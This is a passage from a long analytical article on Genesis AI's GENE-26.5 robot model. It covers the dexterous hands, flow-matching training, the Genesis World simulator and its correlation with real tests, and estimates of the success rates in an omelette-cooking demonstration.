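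Roboticists who watched the task videos identified the hands as products of Wuji, a Shenzhen company that sells hands to other robot developers. This is plausible because Humanoid.Guide's catalogue entry *WUJI HAND 2* describes a five-fingered hand with 20 degrees of freedom, back-drivable direct-drive motors and a soft outer covering. Genesis AI also says it replaced the "vendor-supplied controller" on its robot arms, so it had bought at least some of the platform from a supplier.

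But neither Wuji nor Genesis AI appears to have confirmed the identification. The specifications are not enough to identify the hands, because the description of the Wuji hand would also fit Hand 1.0 almost word for word. In the egg video, the robot wears latex gloves, as TechRadar mentions, and these hide details that would help identify the hands. Even if Wuji made them, it is unclear which generation they belong to. Humanoid.Guide also describes a hand called the WUJI Hand, which can report its state up to about 1,000 times a second. The filmed hands were almost certainly not Hand 1.0, and Wuji probably made them.

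Robotics companies commonly buy hands from other manufacturers. EconoTimes' *Agile Robots' Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026) reports that Nvidia and the robot maker Agile Robots chose the WUJI Hand 2 for a research platform they announced in October. If Genesis AI also bought its hand, the videos are arguably stronger evidence for the model, since it managed the tasks without a hand built to match the glove, and weaker evidence that robots need such a hand.

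Genesis AI has since put its own hands on Eno, a general-purpose robot it unveiled in June, according to The Robot Report's *Genesis AI launches Eno general-purpose robot* (2026). The company lists the same 20 back-drivable degrees of freedom and one-to-one size match on Eno's product page. TechEBlog's *Genesis AI Eno General Purpose Robot* adds that the fingertips and palms contain small cameras and touch sensors, which Genesis AI did not mention in its launch description of Hand 1.0.

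### Four objects in one hand

One of the May videos supports the case for fingers over grippers. The robot holds four objects in one hand, each with a different type of grasp, before sorting them into bins. Genesis AI's blog post doesn't name the four grasps. A person might trap one object against the palm with the little finger and hold another between the two middle fingers, leaving the thumb and index finger free to pinch a third.

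Picking up an object while holding others requires fingers that move independently. While the thumb and index finger reach for the next object, the other fingers must stay still and keep their grip, even as the hand turns. A gripper with two flat jaws can squeeze several objects together, but it cannot release them one at a time into different bins.

The company says the task shows "efficiency gains over gripper systems" but gives no times for either system. A gain could come from making fewer trips. For a rough estimate, suppose the bins are two seconds away from the objects, each grasp takes one second and each release takes half a second. A gripper needs 5.5 seconds per object, including the trip back, or 22 seconds for four. A hand that carries all four at once needs 11.5 seconds for one round trip, four grasps, four releases and three moves between bins, at perhaps half a second per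 move.

The advantage depends on the hand grasping quickly while already holding objects. If each grasp takes 3.6 seconds, the hand is no faster than the gripper. It also loses time if it drops an object while reaching for the next one. Shorter trips reduce the advantage too, and an engineer can often shorten them by moving the bins. Two cheap grippers, one on each arm, would finish in about 11 seconds, though two hands could be faster if there were enough objects to sort.

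Simple grippers also have fewer parts to break. If each motor has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 18% for a hand with 20 motors, compared with 1% for a one-motor gripper. The hand might keep working with a dead joint, but the policy would have to control a hand unlike the one it trained on.

Sorting is therefore a weak argument for five fingers, and tool use is a better one. People designed pipettes, scissors and spray bottles for a hand with a thumb and several fingers, so a robot that can use them needs no special attachments. Such a hand would be more useful to a laboratory that changes its procedures every week than to a factory that repeats one job for years and can pay for an attachment.

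Kyber Labs, which also develops robot hands, has chosen a middle course. According to Koetsier's *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*, the company puts cheaper, force-sensitive hands into narrow jobs and improves them based on how they perform there. Its co-founder Tyler Habowski told Koetsier shortly before the GENE-26.5 launch that "literally zero robot hands" were doing routine work. Habowski has an interest in making rivals' demonstrations look remote from real work, and "zero" may be an exaggeration, but Genesis AI had not yet deployed a robot with a customer.

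### Strength, durability and price

A human-sized hand with 20 motors would have been unusual a few years ago, but by the summer of 2026 there were many like it. Gasgoo counted more than 20 firms showing dexterous hands at the Shanghai conference, and one of the hands had 38 degrees of freedom. The same week, another Chinese company announced a hand with 47, of which 42 were independent. Having so many more degrees of freedom than a human hand is of little use to a developer who wants to copy human movements.

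| Hand | Drive | Degrees of freedom | Weight | Published force or load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Hand 1.0 | Direct | 20 | Not published | Not published |
| WUJI Hand 2 | Direct | 20 | 0.6 kg or 0.9 kg; the catalogue gives both | 10 kg |
| Linker Hand O30 | Direct | 20 | 0.74 kg | 30 kg rated load |
| ROBOTIS HX5-D20 | Direct | 20 | Not given | 15 kg nominal, 20 kg peak |
| Honda multi-fingered hand | Not given | 16 | Not given | 50 N continuous at the fingertip |

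The loads aren't comparable, because a hand that can carry a heavy bag on hooked fingers may pinch only lightly with its fingertips. Inspire Robots says one of its industrial hands carries 15 kg but presses with 30 N at the fingertip, the weight of about 3 kg. Humanoid.Guide's *Genesis AI unveils Eno, a headless humanoid with dexterous hands* cites a Forbes report that gives Eno a provisional load of roughly 3 to 5 kg per arm. That figure limits what the robot can lift but doesn't measure how hard the hand can pinch or twist, which matters more for opening a jar.

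Skill with delicate objects was no longer unusual either. In October, *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) described a hand from the Chinese company Agilink that learned to split silk strands, thread a needle and stitch, with guidance from a master of Suzhou embroidery. These tasks are at least as delicate as anything in the May videos, although this too was a demonstration rather than a measured trial.

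Durability may be a more serious obstacle to selling hands. Honda reports more than 450,000 cycles in its durability tests. A hand that closes once every five seconds, eight hours a day, would reach 450,000 cycles in less than four months of weekdays. Honda's hand may last much longer than the test, and the test cycles may be harsher than ordinary work. Genesis AI has published no equivalent figure. At a robotics conference in September, Inspire's head of strategy, Liu Wenrui, named reliability, testing standards, component compatibility and cost as the industry's main problems with hands, according to Gasgoo.

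Sun could not give TechRadar a price for the Genesis hand. The WUJI Hand 2 costs $16,000 in Humanoid.Guide's catalogue, or $32,000 for a pair. TMTPost's *Hangzhou-based Dexterous Robotic Hand Startup Raises Nearly RMB 1 Billion* says hands make up 15% to 20% of the cost of a humanoid robot. At that share, a robot with a $32,000 pair would cost about $160,000 to $210,000, which is a lot for a machine that moves boxes or caps tubes.

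Mass production should lower prices, and some Chinese makers have a head start. Linkerbot, which makes the Linker Hand, said in *10,000 Dexterous Hands Shipped, $150 Million Raised* (2025) that it was already producing more than 1,000 hands a month. It also claimed that its O6 model lasted ten times as long as alternatives at a twentieth of the cost. Part of that saving may come from simpler designs, since the company sells hands with as few as six degrees of freedom. Genesis AI cannot simplify its hand in the same way without giving up its match with the human hand.

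## How the GENE-26.5 model works and how it was tested in simulation

A hand that matches the glove is useful only if a model can learn from what the glove records. Most robot policies learn to predict actions from observations, so they need recordings that contain both. Recordings of people contain no motor commands, and those made only with a camera also lack touch data. Genesis AI designed GENE-26.5 to learn from all of these recordings, regardless of which data they lack.

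### Inputs and outputs

The model works with language, vision, proprioception, touch and action. Proprioception is a robot's sense of its own body, in practice mostly its joint positions. When the model controls a robot, it takes the other four as input and outputs actions. In training, any of the five can be input or output.

This is possible because Genesis AI models "a joint distribution over trajectories". A trajectory is a record of how all the signals change over a stretch of time, and a joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of them. For a very small example, suppose that 100 recordings show a technician either twisting a cap or lifting the tube:

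| | Twists the cap | Lifts the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Cap is loose | 45 | 5 |
| Cap is tight | 5 | 45 |

A conventional policy would learn only to predict the action from the state of the cap. For example, when the cap is loose, the technician twists it in 45 of 50 cases, or 90%. The full table can also be used to infer the state of the cap from the action. If the technician lifts the tube while a finger hides the cap from the camera, there is a 90% chance that the cap is tight. Each of these is a conditional query, a request for the probability of one thing given another. A table for real video, finger positions and touch would have far too many cells to store, so a neural network has to approximate it.

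Genesis AI lists several tasks that become conditional queries in this way. It doesn't define them, but the terms have fairly standard meanings:

| Query | What is known | What the model fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Instruction, pictures, joint positions, touch | The next actions |
| State estimation | Pictures and other sensor readings | Where the hand and objects are |
| Inverse dynamics | The situation before and after | The action that led from one to the other |
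| Generative simulation | The current situation and a planned action | What happens next, for example as video |
| Goal inference | A recording of someone working | What the person is trying to do |
| Value estimation | The attempt so far | How well it is likely to end |

The company describes these abilities as goals of the design. Its videos demonstrate only control, and it has published no scores for the others.

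The main advantage of the approach is that the model can learn things like how a tomato rolls under a knife from videos without any recorded actions. But a network that predicts everything may use much of its capacity on details that don't matter for control, like the pattern on the kitchen tiles. Genesis AI could test whether this trade-off is worthwhile by training a conventional policy of the same size on the part of the data that such a policy can use, then comparing how often the two succeed, but it has not published that comparison.

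The design can also draw on existing models. A vision-language model, which connects pictures with text, already contains much information about what a whisk looks like and what people do with one. A world model, which Genesis AI defines as a video generator that takes actions into account, contains information about how things move. Genesis AI says the joint distribution "can leverage both". That wording doesn't make clear whether GENE-26.5 does, and the company doesn't name any existing model that it started from.

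### Why an average movement can be the wrong one

People often do the same thing in different ways. Suppose that a jar stands between a robot's hand and a whisk. In half of the recordings, people reach around the jar 10 cm to the left, and in the other half they reach 10 cm to the right. A simple way to train a policy is to have it predict one number, the sideways position $c$, and to penalise the squared error. The average penalty is then

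$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c-10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c+10)^2 = c^2 + 100$$

This is smallest at $c = 0$, so the best-trained policy sends the hand straight into the jar, which nobody in the recordings did. More data doesn't help, because the average of a million such recordings is still zero. The policy needs to pick one of the two routes and stick to it.

Flow matching solves this by training a network to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. During training, the software takes a real value $x_1$ from a recording, such as a joint angle on some suitable scale, and a random number $x_0$. It then picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

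$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t = 1$ it is the real value. The network receives $x_t$, the time $t$ and the context $c$ (here, the pictures, the instruction and so on), and it has to predict the direction from the noise to the data. Training minimises the squared error

$$\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction.

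For example, if $x_0 = -0.4$, $x_1 = 0.8$ and $t = 0.25$, the mixture is $0.75 \times (-0.4) + 0.25 \times 0.8 = -0.1$ and the target is $0.8 - (-0.4) = 1.2$. If the network predicts 1.0 from this mixture, its squared error is 0.04, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next prediction closer to 1.2.

To produce a movement, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the network's predictions in small steps. If it started at $-0.4$ again and the network predicted 1.2 every time, ten steps of 0.12 would bring it to 0.8. In practice the prediction changes from step to step, which is how the method handles the jar.

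The penalty is still a squared error, so the network still predicts an average, but only over the recordings that could have led to the particular mixture it is given. If the left route is $-1$, the right route is $+1$, and the noise comes from a standard bell curve, the average destination at the start is the middle, because the starting noise is unrelated to the route. If the value has reached 0.5 at the halfway point, $t = 0.5$, the starting noise must have been 0 for the right route or 2 for the left. The bell curve makes a value near 0 about seven times as likely as a value near 2, so the right route has a probability of about 88%. The average destination is then $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$, and the network's prediction pushes the value further to the right. By the end, the value is almost certain to have settled on one side. Different starting noise leads to different routes, so the robot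 sometimes goes left and sometimes right, but hardly ever hits the jar.

A real robot with two seven-joint arms and two hands with 20 degrees of freedom each would need 54 such numbers for every moment, or 1,620 for a movement described at 30 moments. Flow matching treats all of them as a single point in a space with 1,620 dimensions and moves them together. If the software chose each finger's values separately, the thumb might follow one way of rolling a cap while the index finger followed another. Genesis AI refers to this advantage when it says that the method preserves "coupled temporal dynamics".

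The same procedure can fill in missing signals. The software keeps the known signals fixed, starts the unknown ones as noise and uses the network to denoise them. The quality of the result is limited by the relationships between signals in the training data.

Other developers were using flow matching to control robots well before GENE-26.5. Genesis AI's more distinctive choice is to apply it to all the signals together. The company has not published the network's size, how many steps it takes to produce a movement or how far ahead it plans, so an outside laboratory could build something similar but could not reproduce this model.

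### How much robot data each skill needs

Genesis AI describes pre-training the model on human demonstrations, aligning it with the robot using a small amount of robot data, and then improving it with feedback from the real world and simulation. The model also needs fine-tuning for hard new skills.

The company and its chief executive have given different figures for the amount of task data. The launch blog post sets a limit for most of the hard skills of one hour of robot data, or 200 episodes if the skill takes under 20 seconds. Zhou told Business Insider that a complex skill lasting 30 seconds requires a few hours of human data and less than 30 minutes of robot data. Lifeboat Foundation's *Meet The AI Robot That Can Cook Meals, Solve Rubik's Cubes* repeats his figures by way of Times Now.

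The robot figures are compatible. Two hundred 20-second episodes total 67 minutes, but both numbers are upper limits, so the real total can easily be under an hour. Thirty minutes of a 30-second skill is 60 episodes, which is also under the limit. The company tested fine-tuning on tasks with about 20 to 30 minutes of data each, so Zhou may have had something similar in mind.

The few hours of human data are a bigger difference, because the blog post leaves them out of its figure for each skill. If people recorded those hours specifically for the task, a new skill takes several hours of human recording in addition to the half-hour on the robot. Human recordings are much easier to make than robot recordings, so this would still be a good result, but less impressive than a model that learns the skill from half an hour of data in total.

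Recording an hour of data takes more than an hour of work, because someone has to put the objects back after every episode and some episodes will be too poor to use. If an operator makes 180 recordings of 20 seconds each, and each reset takes 40 seconds, one hour of data takes three hours to record. Resetting the cooking task also requires a fresh egg.

Notebookcheck reports that the cooking demonstration required several hundred recorded motion sequences. The total amount of data depends on how long each sequence is. The recipe takes four minutes and has more than 20 subtasks, so a subtask lasts at most 12 seconds on average. Three hundred recordings would total about an hour if each covered a single subtask, or 20 hours if each covered the whole recipe. An hour seems more likely given the company's other figures, although that would mean only about 15 recordings per subtask.

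### One set of weights for all the tasks

Using a single model for everything except the piano pieces seems to conflict with fine-tuning for each task, since training a model separately on cooking and on pipetting would produce two models with different weights.

The company doesn't describe its fine-tuning procedure. Most likely, it pooled the recordings from all the tasks and fine-tuned the model on them together, which would be an ordinary way to train a robot model and would make both statements true. The instruction and camera images would then be enough for the model to identify the task. Alternatively, the tasks might share most of the network but each have a small add-on of its own, though that would stretch the meaning of "a single model with shared weights".

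Sharing weights across skills is an achievement because skills can interfere with one another in training. For example, a model that learns to squeeze a spray bottle could get worse at holding an egg. But this is evidence about how many skills one network can hold, not about whether it can do a task it has never trained on. Zhou's account of how much data a complex skill takes means that the skills in the videos are not zero-shot.

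Networks that train only on a new task tend to lose some of what they learned before, so Genesis AI may have to mix in the old recordings whenever it adds a task. A laboratory teaching its robot to use a new centrifuge would also want to know whether the robot can still pipette afterwards. Testing a model on all its old tasks after every change takes a lot of robot time, which is one reason Genesis AI moved most of its testing into simulation.

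### What improves with scale

Genesis AI reports three results about scale. The first comes from open-loop evaluation, in which the model sees part of a recording and predicts the actions that follow, without moving a robot. The company measures the error, or loss, by comparing these predictions with the recorded actions, using recordings that it kept out of training.

The loss fell as the company used larger models and more computing power. Each model's improvement eventually levelled off, and larger models levelled off at a lower loss. Language models behave in much the same way, and researchers often describe the pattern with a formula such as

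$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $L_\infty$ is the level at which the loss settles, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to the results. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the remaining gap. Genesis AI's text gives no value for $\alpha$, no parameter counts and no amounts of computation. A customer or investor therefore can't use it to estimate how much a better model would cost.

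A low open-loop loss is also a poor predictor of how well a policy will work on a robot. If a policy moves the hand 1 mm too far to the left at every step, the error stays at 1 mm in an open-loop test, because each prediction starts from the recorded position. On a robot, the errors add up. After 20 steps, the hand is 2 cm from where it should be and the camera shows a scene unlike anything in the recordings. The test can also be too harsh. A policy that goes around the jar to the right gets a large penalty if the person in the recording went left.

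Genesis AI found this problem in its own models. In a blog post on 27 May, three weeks after the launch, it compared three models on real robots and found that their open-loop scores did not reflect the differences in real performance. Those scores were similar to the loss in the scaling result, but not identical. The company still finds open-loop scores useful for spotting serious failures, but the falling loss is fairly weak evidence that larger GENE models make better robots.

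The second result is more informative because it comes from closed-loop evaluation, in which the model's actions change what it sees next. Genesis AI ran this evaluation in simulation, with different tasks, lighting, backgrounds, objects and instructions. Each point in its plot covers 200 evaluation setups and over 150 hours of robot time, and the whole plot would have taken 2,700 hours on real robots. Models pre-trained on more data did better on these tests without further training.

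Dividing 2,700 by 150 gives at most 18 points, but they are based on many attempts. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes a typical evaluation of around 40,000 attempts, which would take about 166 hours on a physical robot. If this is the same kind of test, each setup gets about 200 attempts of 15 seconds. At a 50% success rate, the random error in the overall rate across 40,000 attempts is only about half a percentage point either way, so chance is unlikely to explain a visible trend.

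Fifteen seconds is long enough to pick up a cup or perhaps open a drawer. It is much shorter than the four-minute recipe, so the simulated tests probably provide little evidence about whether a robot can complete a long task without a mistake.

Genesis AI's text also leaves out the success rates. Improvements from 5% to 15% and from 70% to 90% would both support the conclusion that more data improves zero-shot performance, but only a robot at 90% would be close to the "instant deployment" the company wants. If the zero-shot rates were very high, the company would have had an obvious reason to include them and less need to fine-tune the model for its videos.

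The third result concerns fine-tuning, which the company tested on real robots with tasks it had excluded from pre-training. Models with more pre-training data adapted faster, needed less task data and reached a higher final performance. This is the most commercially relevant result, because a customer is likely to want a few particular jobs done well. Again, the company doesn't give the size of the effect. Halving the data needed for each skill would be a strong reason to collect millions more hours with the glove, but a 5% reduction might not cover the cost of the gloves.

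### From open-source engine to Genesis World

The company runs these tests in Genesis World, which began in December 2024 as an open-source simulator called Genesis. Zhou was one of its developers.

The first version attracted attention mainly for its speed. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* reported that it could run simple simulations at up to 43 million frames per second. That figure is the total for many copies of a scene running in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). If 30,000 copies ran at once, each would run at about 14 times real speed. This is very useful for training and testing, where each copy can try something different, but it would not make a single four-minute recipe run 430,000 times faster.

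One critic argued in a blog post that the engine was 150 times slower than advertised, or about 290,000 frames per second. The developers replied with benchmarks against other GPU simulators, with the robot still and moving, and with collisions on and off. These conditions have a large effect on speed. Simulating a robot arm that stands still and touches nothing takes little computation because the software has no contacts to work out, whereas a hand holding an egg has many contacts that constantly change. The advertised speed therefore applies to roughly the opposite of what GENE-26.5 does, although even 290,000 frames per second would be 2,900 times real time.

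Genesis AI has since rebuilt much of the simulator, and on 27 May it presented the result as Genesis World 1.0. It has three main parts:

- Nyx draws the pictures that the model sees. It traces how light bounces around a scene, and the company is aiming for 4 milliseconds or less per high-definition frame on a powerful consumer graphics card.
- The physics engine calculates how things move. It covers rigid objects, cloth, liquids, grains and soft solids.
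- Quadrants translates the simulator's Python code into fast code for different processors. Genesis AI developed it from an existing open-source compiler, Taichi, and reports speeds up to 4.6 times higher on its robot benchmarks.

Contact is the hardest part of the physics to simulate. Simple simulators let two objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, so a simulated finger can sink into a tomato or a thin cable can slip through a hand. A more careful method, incremental potential contact, adds an energy that rises without limit as the gap between two surfaces closes, so they can never pass through each other. But this makes the equations very hard to solve when a hand grips something tightly and many gaps are close to zero. Genesis AI's new solver instead repeatedly adjusts the contact forces until no overlap remains. The company reports that it is up to 103 times faster than the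 older method in complex scenes. Like the 43 million frames, this figure is a maximum, and the gain in an ordinary kitchen scene could be much smaller.

The company's list of simulated hardware includes hands from Wuji and Sharpa, its own hand, a gripper and a robot arm from Tianji. It would make sense for the company to simulate the hands it was testing the model on, so including Wuji's hand slightly strengthens the case that Wuji made the hands in the May videos.

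### Why the company keeps simulated data out of training

Genesis AI originally planned to generate training data in simulation, but started with evaluation instead. It says real recordings turned out to be affordable at the scale it needed. A simulator also doesn't produce useful data by itself, because someone has to invent the tasks, define success and find a way to generate good movements. The company built an automatic pipeline for this, but found that the data still needed a lot of work to resemble what robots encounter in practice.

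Keeping simulated data out of training also makes the test results easier to interpret. If a model is trained and tested in the same simulator, a higher score could mean that it has become better at handling objects or that it has adapted to the simulator's errors. For example, if simulated cups are slightly too sticky, the model might learn to hold them loosely. A model that has never trained on simulated data can't have learned to exploit such errors. Genesis AI says that earlier work on testing robot foundation models in simulation had to mix some simulated data into the training, usually because the images or physics were not realistic enough without it.

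This separation requires a very good simulator. When a model fails in simulation, the cause may be a bad policy or a flaw in the simulator, such as a strange-looking shadow. To find out which, the company built a rig that runs the simulator and a physical robot side by side from the same starting position. Engineers can feed the model pictures from the real camera, the simulator or a blend of both, and do the same with the joint positions. If the simulated and physical robots behave alike with real pictures but diverge with simulated ones, the fault is probably in the rendering. If they diverge even with the same pictures, the engineers can look at the physics or the control software.

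The company has kept simulated data out of GENE's training so far, but it plans to train future models in simulation through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and adjusts according to the results. It already used this method for the separate piano policy. Once GENE trains this way, its simulated test scores will be weaker independent evidence, and the company will need more tests on real robots to check them.

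### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

In its launch press release, Genesis AI said that robots behave much the same in its simulator as they do on real versions of the tasks. The release gave no figures, but the company published some on 27 May. It tested three models of different sizes and designs, called Small, Medium and Large, on 14 tasks both in simulation and on real robots, with 200 episodes per task. If each model did 200 real episodes of every task, that makes 8,400 real attempts.

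The company reports a Pearson correlation of 0.8996 between simulated and real performance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.93. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in real scores that a linear fit to the simulated scores accounts for. This is 81% at the central estimate, but only 55% at the lower end of the interval.

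Genesis AI also writes that simulation correlates with real tests "at 89%". A correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates rise and fall together, not how often they match. If every model succeeded half as often in reality as in simulation, the correlation would still be 1. The company can therefore use the simulator to compare models, but the correlation doesn't show that a model with an 80% success rate in simulation would also succeed 80% of the time in reality.

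A high correlation can also come from differences between tasks rather than between models. Picking up a block is easier than inserting a plug, both in simulation and in reality. A simulator that captured only such differences in difficulty would produce a decent correlation across 14 tasks, but it could be useless for deciding which of two models is better.

The other statistic deals with that problem more directly. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, looks for pairs of models that the simulator puts in the wrong order. For each model, it takes the worst such mistake, measured by the real difference between the two models, and then averages over all $N$ models:

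$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; \lvert R_i - R_j \rvert \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a model's real success rate, $S$ is its simulated success rate, and the last term is 1 if the simulator ranks the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three models succeed 50%, 60% and 80% of the time in reality but 45%, 42% and 75% in simulation. The simulator reverses the order of the first two, which differ by 10 points in reality. The models' worst mistakes are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, which average to an MMRV of 0.067.

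Genesis AI's MMRV was 0.0166, with a confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.047, which means that the simulator's ranking mistakes involved differences of less than two percentage points on average. A low MMRV can mean that the simulator ranks models accurately, or that the models are nearly equally good. If the three models were within two points of one another on every task, the MMRV could not exceed 0.02 even if the simulator ranked them at random. The company says that the models differed in real performance but doesn't say by how much, and with three models there are only three pairs to compare.

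The confidence intervals come from resampling the results a million times. This is a sound way to estimate how much chance affected the results of the episodes the company ran, but it doesn't measure how well the simulator would do on other tasks. The company doesn't list the 14 tasks it chose, and blocks and cups would be a much easier test of a simulator than cables, tape or raw egg. It is also unclear how many of the tasks used five-fingered hands, since Genesis World can simulate simple grippers too.

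Genesis AI also claims that Genesis World's "reality gap" is 45% smaller than that of the next-best simulator, which it doesn't name. The company measured the gap with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. The result is evidence that Genesis World's images look more like the company's real camera images than the other simulator's do, but the measure doesn't test the physics.

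The figures make it quite plausible that Genesis AI can use simulation to choose between models, which is mainly what it wants simulation for. They also give the closed-loop scaling result more support than it had at the launch, when readers had to take the simulator on trust. They don't establish that robots perform about as well in reality as in simulation. A table with both success rates for each model and task would largely settle that, and the company must already have the numbers.

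### Faster tests and more of them

Simulation makes evaluation much faster. Genesis AI says a typical evaluation would take more than 200 hours on one real robot, while Robotics and Automation News reports 166 hours, perhaps because only one figure includes time for resetting the scene. In simulation, it takes less than half an hour on a cluster of GPUs, and nobody has to supervise a robot for five working weeks. The costs can't be compared because the company doesn't give the size of the cluster.

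Engineers can also change one condition at a time in simulation, which is difficult with real lights and cameras. Genesis AI varies the lighting, background, object positions, instruction wording and several other conditions, and measures how much of its normal performance a model keeps. A model that falls from 80% to 40% under dim light has kept half. This measure is useful for deciding what data to collect next, but it can make weak models look robust. A model that falls from 10% to 9% has kept 90% of its performance and would look far more robust than the first, even though it performs much worse in both normal and dim light.

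The company says that repeating a simulated test gives bit-for-bit identical results. This is hard to achieve because GPU simulators often gain speed by giving up some physical accuracy or repeatability. Repeatability helps engineers identify which change to a model affected its results, but those results can still be wrong, for example if the simulator uses incorrect friction values.

Genesis AI compares its approach with that of self-driving car developers, and notes that Waymo drives around 20 million miles a day in simulation. The comparison is useful but limited, because cars mainly need to avoid touching other objects, so a driving simulator can model contact fairly crudely. A simulator for robot hands must model contact accurately, including how an eggshell cracks and how tape sticks to a cable. According to Dina, by November the company was using Genesis World to test its model across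 millions of scenarios. At 40,000 attempts per half-hour, a million attempts would take about 12.5 hours.

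## Cooking and one-handed egg cracking

Genesis AI's main evidence outside the simulator that its robot can complete a long task is a video of it making an omelette with diced tomato. The recipe takes four minutes and has more than 20 subtasks, and the robot uses a towel, a salt mill, a whisk, a knife, a spatula and a frying pan. Genesis AI describes the setting as "unsimplified".

Three months earlier, Epoch AI had found that the gap between what robots had demonstrated and the full task was wider in cooking than in any other household job it assessed. Robots had grilled meat and made sandwiches, but none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad. The video is a real step forward because an omelette, though modest, is a complete recipe. Epoch AI also found no robot that had learned a new recipe by building on skills it already had. The video doesn't show this either, because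 the model was trained on recordings of this particular task.

### What the hard steps demand

A whole egg weighs about 0.6 N, and two rubbery fingertips can hold it up by pressing with roughly that much force each. The shell usually withstands 30 N or more if the load builds up slowly and spreads over a wide area. A hard fingertip pressing on one spot will break it with less force, but the robot still has a lot of room for error.

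Breaking the egg is the first difficult step. A cook normally taps it on a hard edge. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 17 mm between frames of an ordinary 30-frame-per-second camera, so the images arrive too late to correct the tap. The policy has to get the speed right beforehand, because a tap that is too gentle only dents the shell and one that is too hard leaves fragments in the bowl.

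The fingers must then switch almost at once from squeezing to pulling. In the usual one-handed grip, the thumb and first two fingers hold one half of the egg while the other two fingers hold the other half against the palm. The two groups have to move apart without losing their grip on a shell that is now wet and much weaker. If either group lets go too early, half the shell falls into the bowl. The robot may have to do this with little or no sense of touch, since the filmed hand may have had no touch sensors.

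Afterwards, the robot wipes yolk off its fingers with a towel, which made TechRadar's reporter briefly forget that the hands were robotic. The wipe also matters because slippery fingers could make the robot drop the next tool or fail at a later step.

Cutting the tomato takes two hands, one to turn it and one to cut. The skin resists the blade and then suddenly gives way. If the arm yields like a spring, by 1 mm for every 0.5 N, and the blade needs 10 N to break the skin, the control software has to set the blade's target 2 cm below the surface. The blade then jumps towards that target when the skin splits. A stiffer arm would jump less but would also hit harder if it touched something by mistake. The other hand must stop the tomato from rolling and keep its fingers away from the blade. After a few cuts, that hand is holding a loose stack of slices.

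To carry the diced tomato on the flat of the knife, the robot first has to reorient the knife in its hand. It presses the knife against the cutting board for support while it does this, because turning the knife in mid-air with its fingers alone would risk dropping it. Roboticists call this use of gravity or nearby surfaces extrinsic dexterity. Both hands then complete the transfer. The robot has to keep the blade nearly flat and move it smoothly. If the friction coefficient between wet tomato and steel is 0.2, the pieces start to slide when the blade tilts by about 11°, or when a level blade speeds up or slows down at more than about 2 m/s².

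The other tools need less skill, though each requires a different grip. A whisk moves fast against little resistance, and a pan is awkward to hold because most of its weight is far from the hand. Speed also matters, because a robot that fumbles for 30 seconds before picking up the spatula may overcook the omelette.

### How often the steps work

Zhou gave Business Insider success rates that are not in the company's launch documents. Most cooking steps worked about 90% to 95% of the time, according to Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts Robotic Model GENE-26.5*. One-handed egg cracking and moving the chopped tomato with the knife worked about 50% to 60% of the time. Notebookcheck reports the same figures in the body of its story. Its introduction gives 60% to 70% for difficult tasks, but that range seems to describe the robot's speed, not its success rate.

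These rates are hard to reconcile with Zhou's statement in the press release that the robots work "reliably". To Zhou's credit, the rates are public, and they are much more informative than the video. But the reports don't include the number of attempts. If the robot successfully cracked 11 of 20 eggs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. With 500 eggs, the uncertainty would shrink to about four percentage points either way. In a June talk, Gervet described an operator resetting the objects and letting a robot repeat a task 500 times in a day to get a single figure for that task. He didn't say whether the company had done this with eggs.

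The success rate also depends on how success is defined. A broken yolk doesn't matter in an omelette, because the egg will be whisked anyway, but a shell fragment in the egg or half the tomato on the floor does. A strict examiner and a lenient one could report quite different rates for the same 20 attempts.

People wearing the gloves repeat tasks such as making an egg hundreds of times, according to TechRadar. A few hundred recordings were evidently enough to teach the robot the movement, but not to make it reliable. Thousands more might help, or the hand or its sensors might be the limit.

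A robot in a commercial kitchen could avoid both weak steps by cracking the egg with two hands and tipping the cutting board over the pan instead of carrying tomato on a knife. Genesis AI chose the harder methods to show what the fingers could do. The 50% to 60% success rates are therefore a fair measure of the model's dexterity, but they probably understate how well the robot could make an omelette with the easier methods.

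### The chance of a faultless meal

Genesis AI has published no success rate for the whole recipe. A rough estimate is possible by treating it as 20 steps, of which 18 succeed 90% to 95% of the time and two succeed 50% to 60% of the time. If the steps fail independently and the robot never gets a second try, the chance of a faultless run is between

$$0.90^{18} \times 0.50^2 \approx 0.04 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95^{18} \times 0.60^2 \approx 0.14$$

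or about 4% to 14%. If the recipe needs two eggs and the robot cracks them separately, one of the easier steps becomes a third hard one, and the range falls to about 2% to 9%. Replacing both hard steps in the original estimate with easier methods that work as often as the rest would raise it to about 12% to 36%.

If the robot can recover from mistakes, such as by picking up a dropped whisk, its chance of finishing the meal is much higher than its chance of finishing it without a mistake. The table shows the effect of allowing one retry after a failure, assuming the retry is as likely to succeed as the first try.

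| Second tries allowed | All rates at the low end | All rates at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 14% |
| On the 18 easier steps | 21% | 34% |
| On all 20 steps | 47% | 67% |

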